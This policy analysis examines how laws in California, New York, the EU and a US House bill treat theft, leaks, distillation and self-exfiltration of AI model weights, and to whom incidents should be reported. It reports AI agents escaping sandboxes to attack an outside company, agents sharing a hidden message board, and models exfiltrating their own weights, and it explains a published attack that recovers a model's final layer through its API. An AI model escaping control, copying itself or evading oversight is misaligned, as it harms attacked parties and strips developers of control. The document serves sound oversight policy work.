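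An agent that escapes its sandbox can attack an outside company over the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, while its weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can then stop the agent by switching off the model. If the weights have left too, switching off the original does not stop the copy. A developer that reports an escape should therefore always state whether the weights left its machines.

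Running a copy of one of the largest models requires a cluster of expensive chips, so a model that exfiltrated itself would have to rent, steal or be given computing power. Cloud companies could help find the copy if somebody told them what to look for.

### Unintended release

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent. In a torrent, each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut off. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove the copies on private computers.

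In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French developer Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked copy was quantized, meaning that its weights were compressed by storing each number less precisely. Mistral had put a watermark in it, a hidden mark that helps identify the source of a copy.

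The Meta and Mistral leaks both came from outsiders the developer had given access to. Better security at either company wouldn't have prevented the leaks once the files had left. A duty to disclose only break-ins at the developer's own systems wouldn't cover such leaks, even though developers increasingly share weights with cloud companies, customers and testers.

Neither leak seems to have led to a disaster, and LLaMA's helped many hobbyists and researchers who had never applied for access. But both models were far below the frontier as state law now defines it. A standard estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of training text. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. The apparent lack of a disaster is therefore weak evidence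 about what would happen if someone leaked a model that can take over a corporate network.

### Copying through the public interface

An outsider can learn about a model's weights without access to the files that store them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), using only the kind of access that OpenAI sold to its customers.

The attack exploits the last step of the model's calculation. At that point the model has summarized the text so far as a list of *d* numbers, **h**. It multiplies **h** by a matrix **W**, which has one row for every token the model can produce, to get a score for each possible next token:

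**z** = **Wh**

**z** may contain 50,000 or more scores, but each set of scores comes from only *d* numbers. Suppose an attacker collects the full scores for more than *d* different prompts and puts each set in its own column of a table. Only *d* of the columns will be independent, because all the others are combinations of those. By counting the independent columns, the attacker learns *d*, the width of the model, which developers often keep secret. The attacker can also recover **W** from the table, except for an unknown *d* × *d* matrix that mixes the columns of **W** together.

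OpenAI's interface returned only the highest few scores, but it also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. By raising the scores of different tokens in turn, the attackers could make each token appear in the results and work out its original score.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of the much more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo, but withheld the figure at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering that model's whole final layer would cost under $2,000. They warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block or limit the attack.

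One layer isn't enough to run a model, but the result shows that features of an interface can leak weights. It is also an example of useful disclosure, because the researchers published the method after companies had a chance to respond.

Distillation takes far more queries but produces a usable model. The copier asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains a weaker one to give similar answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Anthropic says the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, and a third American developer disclosed a similar campaign in February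 2026, according to Just Security.

By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged about 670 exchanges. A busy programmer could reach that number through ordinary use, so developers have to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar questions.

Someone who copies a model by collecting its answers gains less than someone who steals its weights. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions developers use to train a model from scratch. The answers are therefore more useful for improving an existing model than for training a new one. The copier also can't inspect the original model's weights or find out what it would do without its safeguards. Closing the copier's accounts limits the damage, but the copier can still use the answers already collected.

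Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic says these campaigns were improper because the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. A report of distillation should therefore give evidence of the deception as well as the volume of queries. The counts here are Anthropic's own, and it has a commercial interest in how governments treat these competitors.

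### Unauthorized use

People can use a model without permission even if nobody steals its weights. They might buy a stolen password, use a customer's account or find an internal system that was left unsecured. In April 2026, news outlets reported unauthorized access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public because of its hacking abilities.

Unauthorized use matters most when a developer has limited a model to selected organizations because it is dangerous. That limit is itself a safeguard, and unauthorized use bypasses it. If a stranger gets into someone else's account for a model that anyone can buy, the main victim is the account holder.

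A developer can usually end intruders' access to a model by cancelling a password. It can also read the records of what they asked, which it can't do when a thief steals the weights and runs the copy on private machines. But if the intruders used the model to find unknown flaws in other companies' software, they still know about those flaws after losing access. The developer should tell those companies what the intruders found, even if the access lasted only an hour.

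The distillation campaigns also involved unauthorized use, since the copiers lied to get accounts. But they belong in a separate category because their purpose was to copy a model, which takes millions of ordinary answers. Someone who wants to misuse a model may need only one dangerous answer.

### How the laws word it

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which Newsom vetoed, had the broadest clause on weights that the legislature has passed. Reportable incidents would have included the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release or escape of a model's weights, as well as unauthorized access to them. An incident would have counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from an attack on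 critical infrastructure.

An early version of New York's RAISE bill used the same list. It required "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm and listed the unauthorized use of a frontier model as a separate kind of incident, according to the New York State Senate. The version legislators passed in 2025 kept both provisions, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

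Under these clauses, a developer could still have argued that the theft of its model increased no risk because the model was no more dangerous than those anyone can download. That would sometimes be true, but it would be hard to claim credibly about the most capable unreleased model in the world.

The eventual laws set a much higher threshold for covering theft. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York later repealed its first version and adopted the same condition, as the final text from the New York State Senate shows. Illinois also has this condition.

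California and New York require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The public may still never learn that those protections failed. Both states ban materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that knew of a theft would take a legal risk by continuing to assure customers that its weights were safe, but it could stay silent about the theft.

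A developer might also have to report a model that exfiltrated itself on the ground that the developer lost property. SB 53 counts intangible property as property, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property from an incident in which a model evades its developer's control. The weights of a leading model could be worth that much, so a regulator could argue that the developer had suffered such a loss even though it kept the original. Both California and New York weaken this argument by excluding any fall in the value of a company's equity. The argument fails if a person steals the weights, because the loss must come from an incident involving something the model did.

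The EU Code addresses theft more directly, asking companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The European Commission defines exfiltration to include access to the weights as well as their transfer, so an incident can count even if the person or model responsible made no copy. "Associated assets" also count, and may include the software needed to run the model.

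The Code probably covers theft by people, because its definition of exfiltration mentions unauthorised actors separately from the model itself. The drafting is awkward, though, because the Code applies when the "involvement" of the company's model led to the breach, and a model that a thief copies from a server isn't involved in the usual sense. The Code less clearly covers leaks, because the definition refers to weights in "secure storage", which doesn't describe a file that a customer's employee has put on a public website.

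Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a draft in the US House of Representatives, is the most explicit of the texts. It covers unauthorized access to weights, theft, and evidence that weights have been exfiltrated or materially compromised. It also covers attempted theft if the developer reasonably judges that the attempt had a credible prospect of success, and conduct suggesting that a model is trying to exfiltrate weights without permission.

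The next table assumes that each event involves a frontier model that every text covers, and that nobody has yet been hurt.

| Event | SB 1047 and first RAISE bill | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | EU Code | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders or insiders | Yes, if it demonstrably raised the risk | No | Probably, if serious | Yes |
| Exfiltration by the model | Yes, on the same condition | Only with deception or a very large loss | Yes, if serious | Yes, including attempts |
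| Unintended release | Yes, on the same condition | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Distillation | Possibly under the RAISE bill, as unauthorized use | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| Unauthorized use | Possibly under the RAISE bill; under SB 1047 only if it enabled critical harm | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Even the broadest proposal in Congress, Moran's bill, does not clearly cover intruders who use a restricted model through a stolen account. Its clause on access concerns access to the weights, and its clause on a model's conduct concerns attempts to escape control, so neither clearly applies if the model only follows the intruders' instructions. The bill lets the Commerce Secretary add kinds of incident by regulation, and this would be a good one to add.

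SB 53 defines a weight as any numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine the model's outputs. Read literally, this includes the single layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered. The federal bill covers only material that is enough to operate the model or substantially reproduce it. Its definition is better because it leaves out fragments that nobody could run.

Legislators who want to cover distillation need a separate rule for it. The New York State Senate's early RAISE bill took the unusual approach of defining a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. A company that cheaply copied a leading model would have faced many of the same duties as the original developer if it spent enough on computing and the model operated in New York. This approach puts the burden on the copier, who knows what the new model can do, but it would be hard to enforce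 against a company in another country.

### Why access should trigger the duty

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report model theft even when it has caused no harm. The strongest reason is that nobody can recall a stolen copy. With most dangerous products, a company that learns of an injury can stop sales and repair what it has sold. A developer can do neither with stolen weights, because the thief controls the copy and has no reason to install an update.

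The harm from a theft is also likely to come later and somewhere else. A thief has to set up the hardware, strip out the model's refusals and choose a use for it, or find a buyer. If there is a 2% chance each month that someone uses the copy to injure a person, the chance that nobody is hurt in the first year is 0.98^12, or about 78%. The chance of at least one injury within five years is about 70%. Under SB 53's rule, the government would usually hear nothing during the first year, when a warning would be most useful.

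A developer may never connect an injury to the theft of its model, because the thief runs the copy on private machines that send the developer no records. If a hospital's computers fail in a cyberattack and a patient dies, investigators may not know that the attackers used an AI model, let alone whose. A duty to disclose that begins with unauthorized access relies on the developer's own security records, rather than on facts about an injury that the developer is badly placed to discover.

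A report is useful even if the copy can't be recovered, because others can act on the warning. Hosting sites can refuse to distribute the files, and cloud companies can watch for customers running them. Other developers can check whether the same intruders have got into their systems. If the model is good at finding software flaws, companies that run important systems can hurry to fix their own flaws before the thief starts looking for them. All of these steps work better if they are taken early.

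A rule based on access needs limits, because strangers probe the computers of any well-known company every day. Moran's test of a credible prospect of success would exclude most of these probes, but it relies on the developer's own assessment of how close the thief came. Regulators could add criteria that are easier to check, such as whether the intruder reached a machine that stores weights, obtained a password or key that would unlock them, or began a transfer. An attempt that met any of these criteria would count even if the developer's defences then stopped it, because a faster intruder might succeed.

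The duty to disclose should also depend on what the person who took the model could already get elsewhere. If the developer has already published the weights, there is no theft to report. If someone leaks a model shortly before its planned open release, the developer loses a few days of control and perhaps the chance to finish safety testing, so a short notice would be enough. The theft of an unreleased model that is more capable than any on the market should get a full report.

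Developers can usually disclose copying through the interface in a periodic summary, because the information emerges over months, the copier obtains no weights and no single query is alarming. Unauthorized use of a restricted model falls between copying and theft of weights, and it deserves its own report if the intruders obtained dangerous help.

### Uncertain attribution, alerted thieves and lost business

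A developer can report that someone gained access or copied a file, and give its reasons for thinking so, without naming the culprit. Developers often don't know who broke in, and sometimes can't tell whether the intruders took anything. Naming the wrong government or competitor could do serious damage. Under Moran's bill, developers would report a "known or suspected" attacker only as far as they know at the time, and the European Commission lets companies record that they don't yet have a piece of information.

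The OpenAI intrusion suggests that waiting to be certain who was responsible before reporting is also risky. OpenAI did not call the FBI partly because of who it believed the hacker was, though the FBI is better equipped to test such a belief. Developers who are unsure who was responsible therefore have a reason to report early and confidentially.

The concern that disclosure could alert the thief is stronger. Investigators may want to watch an intruder who is still inside the network. If the thief learns that the company knows, he can destroy evidence, hide more copies or sell the weights quickly. Publicity can also make a leak worse, because curious people go looking for the files. For example, people who had missed the LLaMA torrent could learn about it from the news.

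This is an argument against publishing immediately, but developers can still tell the authorities. California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and a government can hold back a public notice while an investigation depends on secrecy. People who need to protect themselves should still hear without delay. If intruders have used a restricted model to find a flaw in a bank's software, the bank should be told even if the public isn't.

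Companies' strongest reason to object to reporting a theft is commercial damage, though they have little reason to say so publicly. Customers who hear of a theft may doubt that their own data are safe. Investors may wonder what a model is worth if a competitor has it too. A developer might also fear that describing its weights to an agency would weaken its legal claim to them as trade secrets. Moran's bill addresses this last concern, since submitting a report would not waive trade-secret protection.

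Reporting a theft can harm the company in other ways, but much of that harm comes from the theft itself. If a company can keep its reputation for security only by hiding a failure, its customers are relying on false information, and those who handle sensitive data have a strong interest in knowing. A confidential report to a government agency does the company far less harm than a press release and still lets somebody act.

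Voluntary disclosure is especially unreliable for thefts. Anthropic quickly published detailed numbers about distillation, which made its competitors look bad, while OpenAI kept quiet for more than a year about an intrusion that reflected poorly on its own security. Two cases prove very little, but this pattern is what one would expect when each company decides what to announce.

### What a theft or leak report should contain

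An agency would learn little about a stolen model from SB 53's short reporting form, which a developer could fill in without identifying the model. Developers following the EU Code are expected to report much more, including the chain of events, the model involved, the cause and their recommendations to the authorities.

A report of a theft or leak should give:

- the exact version of the model, and whether the public already has access to it
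- what the taker has, such as complete weights, a compressed copy or a fragment, and whether it includes the software and keys needed to run them
- which safeguards travel with the copy
- what the model can do without safeguards, according to the developer's own tests
- fingerprints of the files
- when and how the taker got in, how the developer found out and whether the route is still open
- who may hold copies, and how sure the developer is
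- what the developer has done and what it wants others to do

It matters which version of a model was taken, because a company may keep several. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, so a copy will also refuse them, although someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Classifiers, account limits and human monitoring run separately and aren't copied with the weights. For some tests, developers also keep a version with the refusals reduced or removed. A thief who took that version would have little or no refusal training to undo, and a report that gave only the model's commercial name would not show which version was taken.

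Recipients can use a model's test results to judge how serious the threat is. An agency that knows only that someone has stolen a model can't decide whether to warn power companies, laboratories or no one. If the developer's tests show that the model is good at hacking but poor at biology, the agency knows to warn power companies first. The developer has usually run these tests already, so including the results takes little extra work.

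A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file with a standard formula. Identical files always have the same hash, and nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. The developer can therefore give hosting sites the hashes of its weight files without sharing the weights. The sites calculate the hash of each new upload and block any match.

Comparing file hashes catches only exact copies, because changing a single number in the file changes the hash. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed version, so hashes of the full-precision files wouldn't have matched it. Developers should calculate hashes for every version they share and also record identifying features that survive small changes, such as a watermark or the sizes and arrangement of the model's layers. If each customer's copy has a different watermark, developers can tell who received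 a leaked file.

The mathematics behind Carlini's attack can help identify copies run as a service. If the service reveals enough of its scores, the developer can check whether they fit the final layer of its own model. A close fit would be strong evidence of copying unless the operator has retrained that layer.

Developers should send hashes of a model's weight files to hosting sites and cloud companies privately at first. The hashes don't reveal the weights, but if they were public, a thief could see which files to alter, and anyone else could confirm that a rumoured leak is genuine.

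## Who should be told

People rarely need all the information a developer has in order to act, and every extra copy can leak. A hosting site can block a stolen model if it has the fingerprints of the files, but it doesn't need to know which employee made a mistake. A security agency might want both.

Sending a secret report to every company that might want it is not much safer than publishing it, because the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of copies. If each organization that holds the report has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and the chances are independent, seven organizations together have about a 7% chance of a leak that year, and a hundred have about a 63% chance.

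### The public

Outsiders who read a published account may notice things that officials miss. Arnold and Llerena observe that academics, policy specialists and employees of OpenAI and its competitors raised many of the useful questions about the Hugging Face hack. These people would have had little to analyse if the companies had reported only to a government office. Publication also lets voters judge whether officials responded to a warning.

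As with jailbreaks, publishing a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet also helps attackers.

Federal officials have given developers conflicting signals about whom to tell. On October 9, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A week later, NIST, the NSA and CISA were more cautious in their key practices, which recommended sharing information publicly when and where required, according to the National Law Review's summary. Caution makes more sense when a flaw is still open. The developer can immediately announce the incident, whom it affected and whether the danger continues, and describe the method after the fix is out.

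### State regulators and the EU AI Office

A regulator can compare reports from several companies and check them against what each company publishes. What it can do next depends on its powers, which vary widely.

In California, frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and so can members of the public. The office must review the developers' reports and may review the public's, according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack. The section that creates this reporting system gives the office no power to demand records, question staff or order a company to fix anything. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by asking a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

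Either office can pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity.

Starting on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may contain very little, since the state decided that even the Hugging Face hack fell below its threshold. Anonymity will also be hard to preserve, because so few companies train frontier models that a description detailed enough to be useful may identify the company. For example, any reader would recognize 1,200 agents sharing a hidden message board as OpenAI's.

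New York's DIGIT launched its reporting portal on November 10. Large frontier developers must register there by January 1, 2027, and the public will be able to report suspected incidents to DIGIT, according to Infobae (2026). DIGIT belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which has collected reports of cyberattacks from banks and insurers for years, so it starts with relevant experience. A new research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

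New York can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for some missing or false filings, after a hearing. For more serious violations by large developers, including failing to report an incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the National Law Review. The Act doesn't let private parties sue over violations.

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So when OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face hack, those officials could ask follow-up questions. But GovAI points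 out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

State officials may use a developer's candid report against it in court. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 over its testing practices, and OpenAI called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lawyers at other developers will probably have that suit in mind when they draft their next report to the state.

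### National security agencies

A security agency can connect an incident to information that no company has. The NSA may recognize a foreign spy service's tools in a break-in, and it can quietly warn defence contractors. CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests frontier models, can check whether other companies' models behave in the same way. In June, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a clearinghouse to review and share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The clearinghouse would be useful when an agent finds a flaw in a product that many companies use.

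Under the key practices, a developer first makes any report that the law already requires, for example to CISA or the police. It then voluntarily shares details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it got into.

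The NSA says its work includes both cybersecurity and foreign signals intelligence (NSA, 2026), and an unfixed flaw in popular software is valuable to an agency that spies on foreign computers. A developer whose agent discovers such a flaw should therefore also tell the software's maker, so that the repair doesn't depend on the NSA.

The worry about CAISSI is political influence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer may hesitate to share its worst test results if it thinks the president's advisers will read them, particularly if it is bidding for federal contracts or opposing the administration in court. The public may also trust the centre's verdicts on models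 less.

Secret dealings between companies and the government can also leave Congress uninformed. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working with developers on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticized its approach as "ad-hoc".

### The White House's unfinished process

The Super Intelligence Force wants reports too, but hasn't yet explained how they will work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon under secretary and the head of the federal personnel office.

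The Force called its October demand for immediate disclosure "not optional", as Curi and colleagues reported, but named no penalty and cited no statute. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September.

The following week, at its first formal meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process, according to Hoefer. Clayton then said that the process should let companies and agencies identify harm and coordinate their responses. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the Force was considering mandatory reporting. On November 12, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

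The most recent meeting, on December 3, was with the companies that signed the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by January 31, 2027. CNA lists no date for reporting incidents to the government. The Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February.

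Until then, developers know that the White House expects immediate reports, but not what counts as an incident or who else will read the reports. The readers could include prosecutors. In November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will coordinate criminal and civil cases and be the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

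### The party harmed

The victim of an agent's actions usually needs the details most urgently, because it can change its passwords, fix the vulnerability, search its logs and warn its customers. California's incident provision requires developers to report to the state or, when lives are in danger, to an authority such as the police, but it does not require them to tell the victim.

The key practices cover victims better. They recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through to reach its final target. Suppose an agent takes over a small web host's server and uses it to attack a bank. The bank will probably investigate, but the web host may never notice, and the agent's code may still be running on its server. The agencies also want developers to give a victim's security staff a timeline and transcripts of what the agent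 did.

Sharing a transcript can cause harm, because it may contain data taken from other victims or a working attack on software that others still use. The developer can remove the other victims' data and send the attack only to people who need it to make repairs. The victim may also use the transcript to sue, which could be expensive for the developer. But that is a weak reason to withhold the transcript, since the victim may be unable to end the harm without the details.

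Clayton wants developers to do more than give notice. He said the Force had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations patch their systems. Some victims will welcome the help, but others may not want to give more access to a company whose agent has just misused their systems, so each organization should decide whether to accept help.

### Other developers

Developers train similar models by similar methods, so a weakness at one company may well exist at the others. If AI agents at one company escape through a flaw in widely used sandbox software, every competitor that uses it needs to know within days.

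The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that drafted the jailbreak severity scale, offers a private channel for this. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Participation is voluntary. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works. Developers that don't belong to the Forum may get no warning.

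Competitors could misuse the channel to learn about an unreleased product, or use regular safety talks to coordinate prices or release dates, which antitrust law forbids. Sharing only a short description of the cause avoids most of this. A competitor needs the name and version of the faulty sandbox software, but not the name of the model that escaped or its test scores.

The legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supports companies in sharing information about digital threats with each other and with the government. In November, CNA reported that the law would expire in December. Even if Congress renews it, it may not cover every AI incident. Congress wrote it for threats to computer systems, and an agent that submits a genuine form on a public website doesn't obviously pose one.

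GovAI recommends that governments ensure lessons reach the whole industry. A regulator could do this by sharing the cause and the fix without naming the company. The warning would then reach small developers as well as the Forum's members, and the company would not have to deal directly with its competitors.

### Customers and hosting sites

Once told of a problem, customers who run a developer's agents can reduce the agents' permissions, watch for the same misbehaviour or stop using the affected version. Their contracts often don't specify when the developer will tell them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop attended by more than 400 people identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and on what vendors must do.

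Contracts are a good way to set what developers must tell their customers, because a hospital needs faster and fuller notice than a company that uses a model to write advertisements. But a small clinic has little power to negotiate with a leading developer, so the law may need to set a minimum.

A large developer has too many customers to expect them all to keep a secret, and a few may be attackers. A notice to all customers should therefore contain only what the developer would publish. The developer can share more with customers that run power stations or hospitals under a confidentiality agreement.

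Hosting sites and cloud companies mainly need the fingerprints and other identifying features of a stolen or leaked model. They couldn't act on details of its capabilities involving dangerous viruses, and sharing those details would create one more place for them to leak from.

### Investors

Until recently, investors in the leading independent AI companies got their information privately. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and in mid-November Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that he had heard the offering would take place that day.

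A listed company has to consider its shareholders as well as public safety. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to publicly report material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

The theft of a leading model's weights would probably meet that test even if nobody was hurt. A listed company could therefore have to disclose a theft that SB 53 lets it keep secret. But the rule fits control incidents badly. The SEC defined an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and information, so an agent that damages only someone else's computers may not count. The visa applications probably wouldn't qualify either, since they compromised no system and cost little.

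When a company tells investors about an incident, it may describe it in whatever way best protects its share price. Shareholders who hear early can also sell before everyone else, so SEC rules generally prevent a listed company from giving material information to selected investors without also publishing it. Publication could alert a thief, but the 2023 rule allows a delay if the US attorney general finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

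Directors can see more than shareholders can, and they can order managers to fix a problem without making it public. Scott Kupor, the personnel director who helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that outside auditors report their findings to company boards and that the government still be able to check them, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The government's check is necessary because a board's duty is to the company, and a company can profit from a risk that falls mostly on other people.

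### Confidential reports that nobody can act on

Public-records laws let anyone request government documents, so a developer's report could become public unless it is exempt. California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries, and California also exempts reports from employees. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, which would probably protect much of what developers send to CAISI.

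California restricts the internal-use summaries further, requiring the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets the state pass on incident reports and employee reports doesn't mention these summaries. Lawyers could argue about whether that omission bars the state from sharing them, but a cautious official would keep the summaries within the office.

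Arnold and Llerena find such limits hard to justify. They argue that most of the burden on the company comes from writing the report, so sharing it only with a state agency that has limited authority wastes most of the benefit. A summary might reveal an unexpected advance in automated AI research, or deceptive behaviour that falls short of a reportable incident. A state emergency office can do little about either, while federal agencies have more expertise in national security.

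They make a similar case for sharing between governments. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with authorities outside the EU with which they have a confidentiality agreement. The United States could use such an agreement to learn of incidents that developers have reported only in Europe.

But the secrecy has a purpose, because an internal-use summary may describe a model that competitors and foreign spies don't know exists. Companies might also write vaguer summaries if they expected more readers, which would be easy because the law barely specifies what the summaries must contain. And federal agencies don't clearly have the authority the states lack. CAISI depends on voluntary cooperation, so if California sent it an alarming summary, more experts would read the document, but they couldn't order the developer to do anything.

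The case for sharing is still stronger than the case against it, provided that the recipient can test the claims in the summary and keeps it equally secret. One or two more expert readers add little to the risk of a leak, and they may be the only ones able to recognize a serious danger. States could name the agencies in advance and keep a log of who opens each file. They could also publish how many reports they received, how many they passed on and how many led to action. Those numbers would show whether anyone was using the reports, without revealing trade secrets.

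### Matching each disclosure to its recipients

Current law requires only some of the table's recommendations. A summary leaves out trade secrets, working attacks and other dangerous details. The table groups investors with the public because both should get the same version.

| Disclosure | Full version | Summary | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test results | Regulators, to check the developer's conclusions; security agencies, to prepare for dangerous capabilities | Public and investors, to compare models; customers, to choose precautions; other developers, to improve their own tests | Hosting sites, which can't act on scores; harmed parties, because an ordinary test harms nobody |
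| Red-teaming practice | Regulators, to judge how hard the testers tried; security agencies, to repeat the attacks | Public and investors, to see how thorough the search was; customers, to learn what remains unfixed; other developers, with the exact attack if it works on their models | Hosting sites, which can't fix the model; harmed parties, because controlled testing harms nobody |
| Theft of weights | Regulators, to check that the developer has closed the route; security agencies, to pursue the thief and warn likely targets | Hosting sites, to block copies; other developers, to look for the same intruder; harmed parties, to defend themselves; customers, public and investors, to reconsider their trust once publicity won't hinder the investigation | Nobody, because a stolen copy can affect every group |
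| Leak of weights | Regulators, to find out how the files got out; security agencies, to assess what strangers can now do | Hosting sites, to remove copies; harmed parties, to defend themselves; customers, public and investors, to know that an unsafeguarded copy exists, without directions to it | Other developers, unless they gave weights to the same customer or supplier |
| Control incident | Regulators, to investigate the cause; harmed parties, to repair everything the agent did on their systems; security agencies, to look for wider danger | Other developers, to check for the same weakness; customers, to restrict the same agent; public and investors, to judge the developer | Hosting sites, unless the weights also left or the agent used their systems |
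| Near miss | Nobody at first, because full accounts of frequent events would overwhelm the readers | Regulators and security agencies, to spot patterns and request more; other developers, to fix shared weaknesses; the party nearly harmed, to close any hole the agent found; public and investors, as yearly counts that show the trend | Customers and hosting sites, which have nothing to do unless the danger continues |

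## Deadlines, protection for those who report, and investigation

An incident occurs, someone at the developer detects it, the developer judges that it must report it, and the developer notifies the authorities. Time can pass at every step, but a legal deadline limits only the time after the step that triggers it.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Discovering the critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours after discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
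| New York RAISE Act | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Knowing or reasonably believing that reportable activity occurred | 7 days | Faster, on a schedule the Commerce Secretary would set |
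| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Included in the schedule |

California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers a critical safety incident, which leaves room for delay. A company that has found a suspicious log could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until its lawyers finish their analysis. In New York, according to the National Law Review, the 72 hours also start when a company learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to extend the deadline by putting off the decision.

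Regulators can rarely see when a company formed a belief. According to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, California's reporting form includes the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Officials therefore can't tell from the form whether the developer met the 15-day limit. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require the date of discovery. A form with all four dates would take a few minutes longer to fill in and would show where any delay occurred.

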